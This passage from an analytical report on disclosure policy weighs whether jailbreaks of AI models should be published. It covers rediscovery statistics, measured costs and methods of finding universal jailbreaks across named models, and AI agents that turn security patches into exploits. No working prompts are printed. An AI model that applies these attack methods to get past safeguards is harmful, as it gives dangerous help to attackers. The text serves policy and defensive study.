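The most principled argument for posting is that the public deserves accurate information about how well models resist jailbreaks. If developers advertise that resistance while contracts bar testers from discussing it, independent posts are among the few checks on the developers' claims. This is a strong argument for publishing results, but researchers can do that without releasing a working prompt. 0DIN reported that the number of its known jailbreaks that worked fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before testing had finished, and 0DIN also uses these results to promote its own scanner. Even so, customers can learn more from counts like these than from a single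 screenshot, and attackers gain very little from them.

### The case against posting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave share most of the posters' complaints but still consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak, because an attacker could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. The reports suggest that some people who intend harm are still learning to jailbreak, and a ready-made prompt would help them most. However, the reports do not establish that the group relies on prompts posted by others.

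The usual defence of full disclosure for software flaws also applies poorly to jailbreaks. An administrator who read about a flaw on Bugtraq could switch off the vulnerable program or block the attack until a patch arrived. Someone who reads about a jailbreak in ChatGPT can't protect themselves from a stranger who uses it to plan an attack. Businesses that build products on the model might add filters of their own, and researchers can learn from the details. But the details are mostly useful for defence to the developers of the affected models, whom a finder could tell privately.

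Posting does at least give every developer equal notice, which CERT/CC did not manage in 2025. Unfortunately attackers get the same notice.

Posting a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear or reveal its system prompt does little harm, so the arguments about credit and pressure may well be enough to justify immediate publication. With weapons-related jailbreaks, a finder can still publicise a developer's failure without revealing the method. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about the unanswered report in August 2026, they named the company and described the kind of help the model had given, but left out the technique.

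### What restrains an independent finder

A person who finds a jailbreak at home cannot be expelled from a professional society or lose a grant, so developers have to influence them in other ways.

Bounties best encourage confidential reporting for the models that are hardest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported in July 2026 that no universal jailbreak was found in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The true cost could be much higher, but bounties of $35,000 and $50,000 could still leave a finder with a profit. Costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models tested and were lowest for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The makers of those two models offered no bounty for jailbreaks, so finders had the least financial reason to report the ones that were easiest to find.

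Criminals may also be willing to pay. Anthropic hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company has also warned that a malicious researcher may sell on the black market if no well-paid legitimate channel exists. Neither source gives a black-market price to compare with the bounties, so it is hard to say whether criminals would pay more than $50,000.

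Closing a finder's account is a serious threat to a professional who needs the model every day, but only a minor nuisance to someone who can open another account, and it has no effect on a person running an open-weight model at home. It also most affects people who report under their own names, because the developer knows whose account to close.

Legal threats have the same weakness, and a confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. That is encouraging, though many of these safe harbours may not cover jailbreaks. Threats can also provoke the publication they are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They treat the case as a warning to companies that overreach legally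 or break their word.

Concern for reputation can lead a finder to keep a jailbreak confidential or to publish it, depending on whose opinion the finder values. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release and would presumably lose that work if it posted the jailbreaks it found. A jailbreaker with a large following on X has nearly the opposite incentive, because people follow the account to see jailbreaks.

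Conscience probably does more than any contract to keep dangerous methods private. Barton-Cooper had received no proper answer from xAI and had no bounty to hope for, yet he and Gleave still withheld the method. He also works in AI safety research, where publishing instructions for misuse would hardly have helped his career, so it is hard to separate conscience from self-interest. And conscience restrains only people who believe that publication would hurt somebody. A finder who wrongly thinks the answers are already in any library, or that the developer exaggerates its models' dangers, can post a jailbreak with a clear conscience.

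## How likely it is that someone else has the same flaw

The Linux rule for bugs found with AI assumes that someone else will soon find the same flaw, while Google's 90-day deadline makes sense only if most flaws stay unknown for about that long. People have tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered, at least in software.

### A formula for rediscovery

If everyone else searching a product has, between them, a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day, the chance that 90 days pass without rediscovery is 0.99 multiplied by itself 90 times, or about 40%. For a combined daily rate of r, and counting continuously instead of a day at a time, the chance that T days pass without rediscovery is exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that at least one other person finds the flaw during an embargo of T days is therefore

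1 − exp(−rT)

In 2004 the security specialist Eric Rescorla used the same formula in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, written in terms of the average wait before somebody finds the flaw, 1/r. Because r is the sum of every searcher's rate, it doubles if there are twice as many equally good searchers, or if a tool makes the same people twice as fast.

| How often other people find the flaw | Chance within 7 days | Chance within 90 days |
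|---|---|---|
| 5.7% chance a year | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 20% chance a year | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 15% chance a week | 15% | 88% |
| Once every two days on average | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The first two rates are close to what studies of software have found, and the other two are hypothetical. At 15% a week, a seven-day embargo will usually hold and a 90-day one will usually fail, so someone who accepts that rate might want to shorten embargoes rather than abolish them. Tarreau's count of about one duplicate a day on the Linux list covers all the bugs on it combined, so the last row does not describe Linux.

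The formula assumes that r stays the same throughout the embargo and that one person's discovery doesn't make another's more likely. Applying a single r to many flaws also assumes that they are all equally easy to find. Rescorla thought this was roughly true, because different researchers probe different parts of a program. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Andy Ozment later called most work on such models "theoretically unsound", particularly because it treats discoveries as independent.

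### What the software studies found

Rescorla wanted to know whether looking for flaws does any good at all. Publishing a flaw along with its fix leads to some attacks, because many users are slow to install the fix. Silence leads to attacks only if a criminal finds the flaw too, but then there is an extra period in which nobody knows to defend against them. Let p be the chance of rediscovery, C_pub the harm from attacks after publication, and C_priv the extra harm from secret attacks beforehand. Disclosure reduces the total harm only if

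p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would add a quarter to the harm, for example, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla thought p was far smaller than that. He studied 1,391 flaws from a US government index and found no convincing evidence that programs run out of flaws as they age. If the supply is nearly endless, two people will seldom find the same one. He did calculate an average wait of 48.6 months for rediscovery, but from data that he expected to overstate how often it happens. With that wait, the formula gives a chance of about 22% a year, or 6% in 90 days.

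Rescorla's conclusion depends heavily on slow patching, and he acknowledged that automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive. A chatbot on its maker's own servers avoids the patching delay, so after a complete fix C_pub falls close to zero and even a small p justifies reporting the flaw.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment counted real cases in which more than one person found the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins credited finders for 182 flaws between 2002 and 2004. By reading the finders' reports and writing to them, Ozment confirmed that 14 of these flaws (7.7%) had each been found independently by at least two people. The count for each flaw stopped when Microsoft released a patch, which took between 43 and 758 days for those 14, so 7.7% is not a yearly rate. Ozment thought the true share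 was higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every later finder.

He also suggested why people find the same flaws. The first reason he listed was that they use similar tools. Another was that news of a new type of flaw or a new target leads many people to look in the same places. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries.

The two best-known estimates were both published in 2017, and they differ. For one of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied 207 flaws that a private group had gathered over 14 years. They put the chance that someone else would independently find a given flaw at 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Attack code for these flaws stayed useful for 6.9 years on average.

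Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, first reported that independent finders rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. They corrected this in October 2017 after discovering that many apparent duplicates in the records for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. The corrected figure is 12.7% of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious:

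| Software | Flaws | Found by at least two parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |

Herr and colleagues dispute RAND's estimate, especially its figure of less than 1% for 90 days. They point out that RAND's data are secret, so nobody can check them, and that only about 61% of the flaws had accurate dates. The two studies also measured different things. RAND measured how often a flaw in a private collection became public, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that two parties had reported to the maker.

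The collection probably also contained flaws that were harder to find, because its owners were professionals who wanted flaws they could use. RAND's rate is therefore a better guide for a flaw that took an expert months to find, and the Android rate is better for a flaw in a popular product that many people search to earn bounties.

A rediscovery rate that seems low to someone who has found one flaw can seem high to a company whose product has many. Android had 287 serious recorded flaws in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 21.9%, Google should expect that other people had also found about 63 of them.

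### Easy flaws and hard ones

If r were constant, a rate of 21.9% a year would mean about 6% in 90 days. But Herr and colleagues found that 20.2% of Android flaws had been rediscovered after three months. For Chrome, the share was 6.9% after one month, 9.5% after three and only 10.2% after a year. Most rediscovery therefore happened soon after the first report, during the period an embargo is meant to cover.

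One explanation is that the average mixes two different kinds of flaw. Suppose one flaw in ten is easy, with a 4% daily rate of rediscovery, and nobody else ever finds the other nine. The formula then gives 7.0% after a month, 9.7% after 90 days and 10% after a year, which is close to the Chrome record. The real division can't be so neat, but the example shows how an average of 10% could be wrong for nearly every individual flaw.

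Another explanation is that one event leads several people to the same flaw. Herr and colleagues mention that when Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google kept finding flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, anyone following their work could see that the scanner was a good place to look. The way the data were gathered also exaggerates the effect, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public. Some of the apparent slowdown after three months is therefore probably due to makers releasing patches.

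Finders can judge how likely it is that someone else has the same flaw by considering how easy it is to find. Someone who found it by running an ordinary AI tool with an obvious request has good reason to think it is easy, unlike the finders Tarreau wanted to exempt, who relied mostly on their own skill.

All four studies predate language models that can search for flaws, so their rates may now be much too low. The closest recent figure comes from OpenAI's Linux findings, a third of which people were already discussing in public. That share is well above the Android rate, but it isn't a count of separate reports to a maker.

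### What duplicate reports leave out

A count of duplicates, like the one for Linux, means little without the total number of reports, and even a percentage depends on how carefully the maker keeps records. In April 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so Herr and colleagues' rate of 3.5% for OpenSSL is probably too low. Short embargoes also reduce the count, because a project that publishes a fix in a week gives a second finder only a week to report. The count can also be too high, because some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect more than one bounty.

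How often a flaw has duplicates also depends on its severity. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. If that pattern is general, a count that includes minor flaws overstates the chance that someone else has found a given severe flaw, the kind that most needs an embargo.

The biggest gap in the evidence is still that attackers don't report what they find. Rescorla deliberately assumed the worst case, in which every rediscovery is by an attacker. Suppose instead that honest finders have a 20% chance of rediscovering a flaw during an embargo, and that attackers find flaws at a ninth of the honest finders' combined rate. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw during the embargo is then about 2.4%.

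Nobody knows the real ratio, and attackers may look for different flaws from the ones that earn bounties. A leak of hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency offers one small piece of evidence. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one was already known from attacks, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against reading this as a rate of 20%, because the leak may have been only a small part of what the agency held.

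### How much searching a jailbreak takes

For jailbreaks, the best evidence comes from measurements of how hard they are to find. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind FAR.AI's ranking of four leading models. The tests started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, public code and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 candidates, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

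The team tried all 1,500 candidates on each model in June and July 2026, using harmful requests in five fields: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again worked on half, on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field, so a universal jailbreak may work only for chemistry, for example.

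| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are probably higher. Timm and colleagues used software to judge the models' answers and compared its judgments with people's on 600 examples. The software missed nearly a quarter of the real successes but counted only about 2% of the failures as successes.

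Expertise made a large difference on these two models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Random search was still enough for an attacker who needs only one universal candidate.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological threats even in the weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had found ten such jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, although the newer version did no better in the other fields.

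When 1,000 random tries all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed. Timm and colleagues converted that limit into the $14,200 figure, which applies only to an attacker who searches in the same way. They left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the model responds, which they say can be particularly effective against the strongest models but cost much more to run. 0DIN's 11 known jailbreaks for Fable 5 suggest that one method can miss jailbreaks that exist, though 0DIN may have set a lower threshold.

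The low prices cover only the fees for using each model, and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. A beginner would have to build something similar first. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct, although they cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models' answers much worse.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long skilled people take to break AI models' safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for the second. The time also depended on the subject. Breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models,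 times ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough" measure, and his team were specialists who had been breaking models for two years. The figures also predate all four models in FAR.AI's table. They are still useful because his team had broken every model it tried, including ones with strong safeguards. He attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent, and says his team's attacks have also become more sophisticated.

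These times are much shorter than a 90-day embargo. If one team can break a model in a working day, the shortage of such teams keeps r low, and better automated tools could make that shortage matter less.

### The same jailbreak or a different one

The formula gives the chance that somebody finds the same flaw. For jailbreaks, that chance can be tiny even when the danger is large. FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Suppose a finder privately reports one combination that works on Grok 4.5, and an attacker then tries 50 combinations at random. The chance that the attacker tries the reported combination is roughly one in two million. But about 6% of random combinations worked on that model, so the chance that at least one of the 50 works is about 96%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance that at least one works is about 60%.

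Requiring an exact match is too strict, because many of these combinations are minor variations on one idea. In their cost estimate, Timm and colleagues allowed for this by giving less weight to candidates that share most of their parts. They explain that ten working jailbreaks may be ten versions of one technique or ten separate weaknesses, and that a model with ten separate weaknesses is easier to break.

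Two finders with different prompts may well be exploiting the same weakness. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's candidates did best in the same fields as the random ones, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting known weak points more effectively, not discovering new ones. This is plausible, but both sets of candidates were made from the same building blocks, so some of the agreement was inevitable. Someone with a new idea might find a different weakness.

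Slides from the 2017 Black Hat talk *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by the researchers behind that year's two software studies, give two opposite explanations for a low rate of rediscovery. Flaws may be so dense that fixing one protects few people, or so hard to find that others are unlikely to come across them. Grok 4.5 fits the first description, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look more like the second, at least to somebody using FAR.AI's methods.

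When a model's flaws are dense, keeping one prompt secret offers little protection. On Grok 4.5, an attacker with the right tools could find another for an estimated $58.

### Where anyone can find one

The claim that anyone can find a jailbreak is closest to the truth for open-weight models. Davies reports much less progress in protecting them, because people who have the model's parameters can remove its safeguards altogether, without learning anyone's secret prompt.

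It is also fair to say that anyone could find flaws in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as they were in July 2026, in every field FAR.AI tested except biology, if "anyone" means a person with suitable software and a few hundred dollars. Many people who might misuse a model lack that software, and a published prompt would save them much more than $58. The abundance of jailbreaks is therefore a poor reason to post a working one.

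Few other people probably know of any given universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone who finds one and publishes it would help attackers a lot. An embargo is therefore worth more for these two models than for any other in the table. It would still do little to stop the most capable attackers if a skilled team could find its own jailbreak within a day, as with the older models Davies describes.

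## Whether an embargo leaves time for a fix that works

Even if nobody else has found a flaw, keeping it secret only postpones the danger unless someone fixes it in the meantime. The value of an embargo therefore depends on how quickly the fix reaches the people at risk and how much an attacker can learn from the fix.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, noticed that two slogans about secrecy contradict each other. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a famous wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the 2004 article in which Swire tried to reconcile them. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing something they would have missed, and how much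 it helps defenders, by teaching them to fix the problem or alerting more of them to it. The answers give four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

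Whether disclosure helps attackers depends largely on how often they can attack. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Surprise helps defenders most when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't share what they learn.

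The model has no numbers, and *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn. A defender who underestimates this will assume that "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard. The objection matters more now because AI tools help attackers learn faster. In June 2026, a reader of Schneier's blog suggested revisiting Swire's criteria in light of AI.

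A burglar has only a few minutes at a front door, but can buy the same lock and practise on it at home. Keeping the lock's flaw secret therefore does little to stop a determined burglar, though it still helps to keep the shape of a particular building's key secret. Publishing the flaw helps owners only if they can afford a better lock.

Attackers can run their own copy of a program as often as they like. Swire compared them to video game players, who post solutions online almost as soon as a game comes out. But security experts told him that knowledge of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly. An unskilled attacker following a script might get stuck at step 23 and not understand why. Swire thought this could justify delaying an announcement until a patch was ready, but an attacker who gets stuck today can ask an AI model for help.

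A hosted model, which runs only on its maker's servers, gives both attackers and the maker some advantages. Aitel (2004), in a mailing-list thread on security and obscurity, quotes Swire's point that attackers can't always keep trying when a program runs on someone else's system. With a chatbot, they can usually try thousands of prompts, and each answer shows them whether the prompt worked. But the maker can watch them, close their accounts and change the filters without notice.

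Swire also imagined a defender bribing a talented hacker to keep quiet, so that other attackers would still be attacking for the first time. Confidential bounties from Anthropic and OpenAI work similarly, and they are most useful when few people can break the model.

### Four kinds of repair

Products differ in who has to act before a repair protects anybody:

| Repair | Who has to act | What remains exposed once a repair exists |
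|---|---|---|
| Replacing a lock | Every owner, usually at their own expense | Every lock still in use, often for years |
| Patching installed software | The maker, then every user | Every device without the update, often for weeks or months |
| Updating a hosted model | The maker alone | Any variants the update misses, and other makers' models |
| Revising an open-weight model | The maker, for the next version only | Every copy already downloaded |

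An embargo works poorly for locks because its end date has little to do with when owners replace them. For software, it gives the maker time to write a patch, but users still have to install the patch after the flaw is public. An embargo works best for hosted models, because the maker can protect every user at once before the finder publishes.

Hosted models have another advantage, because fixing them reveals less about the flaw than a software patch can. Someone who didn't know about a software flaw can compare the patched and old versions to find it. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT's filters, it does not give the public both versions to compare. People who already had the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working, but others learn almost nothing from the change.

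The last good chance to repair an open-weight model is before release. A private report can still be useful after that, because the maker can improve the next version and companies that run the model for customers can add their own filters. But it would be difficult to warn all of those companies without a leak. Swire described the same problem in 2001, when he imagined Microsoft trying to tell only "authorized service representatives" how to fix a flaw in its Outlook email program. Thousands or even millions of people might have needed the secret.

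People who want harmful answers from a downloaded model will not install a safer version, and they can remove the safeguards from the copy they have. In Swire's terms, publishing a jailbreak that works only on downloaded copies therefore helps neither attackers nor defenders much. That changes if the same prompt also works on a well-guarded hosted model.

### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the part of the program that contained the flaw, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see roughly where the flaw was, and anyone who has not updated is still vulnerable. Skilled people have long done this analysis by hand, often taking days or weeks. Three studies from 2026 measured how much of the work AI agents could do.

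In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the published fixes for 100 Linux flaws known to have been exploited. Without internet access or human help, it reproduced 56 of them, at an average of 12 minutes and $2.49 per success. Counting failed attempts, the cost comes to about $7 per reproduced flaw. Repeated runs raised the total to 64. The agent only had to make the system crash, which is usually an early step towards taking control of it. It used an older model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

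Linux fixes are public source code, which is easier to read than the compiled updates that most users receive. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on old and new compiled versions of 100 programs, without source code or any description of the flaw. The agents had to trigger the flaw and, separately, use it to steal a secret file from a test server.

| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Stole the file |
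|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

To see how much the patch helped, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the programs with and without the patched version. It succeeded on five with the patch and two without, a difference too small to establish the size of the effect. When the researchers turned on ordinary protections for the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, it succeeded on only two.

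The researchers had special access to models with their safeguards turned off. An ordinary criminal would need either a jailbreak to get the same help from a hosted model or a capable enough open-weight model. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is already capable enough. It produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

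This is a problem for the Linux developers' policy of posting fixes publicly for bugs found with AI. The policy assumes that other people have already found the bug, in which case a public fix reveals little. If they haven't, attackers may learn of the bug from the fix, and Pu and colleagues note that fixes often take dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions of Linux that people use. The Firefox result is therefore a reason to keep a fix private until an update is nearly ready to ship, at least for severe bugs that others are unlikely to have found.

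Criminals may also have noticed that AI can turn security patches into exploits. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework designed to do this.

### How soon attacks follow publication

The most dramatic figure comes from Himanshu Anand, who declared the 90-day deadline dead. He used a model to turn patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand is an experienced researcher and this was one case, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attackers normally act.

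Records of real attacks are less alarming. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed the 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 to its list of flaws attackers are known to have used. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% the year before.

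VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that the change came in the month after publication. Attackers first used 80 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, about 9% of that year's list, and 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, or 15%. We would expect such a rise if patches and advisories had become easier to turn into attacks, but it doesn't prove that AI was the reason. Garrity points out that the number of flaws attacked before or within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year, even though far more flaws were being published.

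Other sources give much shorter times because they measure something else. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier figures as 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. The average is negative because it includes attacks that began before any patch existed. The figure is good evidence that attackers often find flaws first, but not of how quickly they learn from a patch.

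The security company Rapid7 reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The government's list is much more selective. It had listed 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy machines.

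Users are slow to patch flaws. In a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list. A Moody's study found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Attackers had exploited nearly 39% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 within a month of publication.

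A longer embargo would not solve this, since the delay comes after the patch. It might also encourage makers to take longer. Faster installation would help, and the US government now tells its agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. Hathaway's proposal for automated repair could shorten the earlier stage of producing the patch. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what AI agents can do in security research, finds that agents can already write patches for real software and check them without human help. But most of the evidence that these checks work comes from the agents' developers.

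Garrity's data also offer some support for private reporting. Of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, attackers were known to have used only 14, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. Anthropic's findings accounted for 126 published flaws, with one known attack. If criminals were routinely finding the same flaws during the embargo, there would probably be more known attacks. However, evidence of an attack often appears months later, and VulnCheck can't count attacks that nobody noticed.

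### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed quickly

Google expects addressing jailbreaks to take long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. For instance, a developer might have a model write many variations on a reported prompt, then train a safety classifier to recognise what they have in common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay gives no figures for how many variants such a defence misses or how many harmless requests it blocks.

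The evidence so far is mixed. Kuszmar's jailbreak still worked in slightly altered form after OpenAI's fix, which shows that a developer can stop one version of a technique but not similar ones. Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's expert much better than Grok 4.3 did on biological threats, though not in other fields, so a developer can apparently make large gains in one subject without solving the whole problem.

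Most other evidence, including the UK AI Security Institute's timings and 0DIN's counts, compares different versions or models. It shows improvement, but not how quickly a developer could block a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic may never have been told about some of the jailbreaks that still worked on newer Claude models.

Google and its critics are probably describing different tasks. Blocking a reported technique may take days, while making a model hard to break in general takes months. The difference can be large. If a fix for Grok 4.5 blocked half of the working combinations in FAR.AI's random search, an attacker would need about twice as many tries, and the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak would rise from $58 to $116. To raise it to $14,200, the minimum FAR.AI estimated for Fable 5, the fix would have to block more than 99.5% of them.

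A developer can block more dangerous requests by accepting that more harmless ones will be blocked too. Suppose a filter checks 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it stops 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. This imbalance is hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. The harmless requests would often come from chemists, doctors or security staff, whose questions look most like an attacker's.

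One practical answer is to block too much at first and narrow the filter later. The developer of a hosted model can do this by updating its classifier, which is the part Anthropic changed for Fable 5. The embargo then needs to last only until the broad block is in place and someone has tested it against variants of the jailbreak. Waiting for Google's long-term solution would mean keeping every jailbreak secret indefinitely, because nobody expects a model with no jailbreaks.

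### When one flaw affects many developers

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't safe to publish until the slowest company has fixed its model. If eight companies each have a 90% chance of finishing within the embargo, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all eight finish is 43%. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of companies. If each of the eight has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%.

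Early repairs may do little good until every developer has made them. A company that repairs its own copy of a database that leaks customers' records protects its own customers, but a jailbreak that gives help with a weapon endangers the public, and an attacker can use whichever model still answers. If seven developers block the jailbreak and an eighth with an equally capable model does not, the danger may be almost as great as before.

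Agreements such as the Frontier Model Forum's cover only their members. A finder can still warn a company outside the agreement, but that company has not promised to keep the secret or fix the flaw. It may not reply, as happened when Barton-Cooper contacted xAI, or it may deny that the flaw is a vulnerability, as DeepSeek did. Not warning these companies would protect the secret a little better but would leave their models vulnerable.

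It is probably best to warn every affected developer on the same day and set one date for publishing a limited account of the flaw, whether or not they have all fixed it. A developer outside the agreement would then face the same publicity as a member. The finder could publish without waiting indefinitely for the slowest company or giving attackers a working prompt.

### Publishing in stages

Such a plan works only if publication can leave out some details. Soon after Swire's article appeared, David Byrden complained that Swire treated disclosure as though it had to cover every detail, when even its supporters did not recommend that. Farber (2004) forwarded Byrden's message in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*.

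The first stage is to announce that a flaw exists. Google's Project Zero already does this for software, but there is now some evidence that a hint can be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. This is one person's experience, and it involved open-source software, where an agent can search the code for the flaw described. Still, it suggests that an early notice should name the product but not the type of flaw or the part of the program affected.

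An early notice is safer for a jailbreak, as long as it leaves out the technique. Attackers learn little from being told that a certain model has a universal jailbreak for chemical threats, because most of them already assume that jailbreaks exist. The notice is still useful to customers and governments, especially if it gives the date the developer received the report.

The second stage comes after the repair, or once a deadline passes. The finder could then describe the technique in general terms, name the affected models, and report how long each developer took. This is roughly what Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow. If the deadline passes without a repair, it would be wiser to report the delay but leave out the technique, since an AI tool might be able to rebuild the jailbreak from a general description.

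Working prompts for the most dangerous subjects might never become public. The best evidence for withholding them comes from software. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers had used 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes. The 91% probably describes a selected group of flaws, because VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws equals only about 1.4% of all those published. But ready-made code clearly helps attackers who would otherwise have to write their own, and a ready-made prompt would too.

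Permanent secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check a repair without the prompt. BleepingComputer's editors could not have shown that OpenAI's fix was incomplete without Kuszmar's technique. A finder could avoid this problem by giving the prompt to an independent tester, who would try it and its close variants on every affected model and publish only the results.

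## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is: the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Developers have to decide how dangerous a jailbreak is before they can set a sensible deadline for fixing it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and every user lost access to the model for more than two weeks because of the disagreement.

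### From release to restoration

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block the model's strongest hacking abilities.

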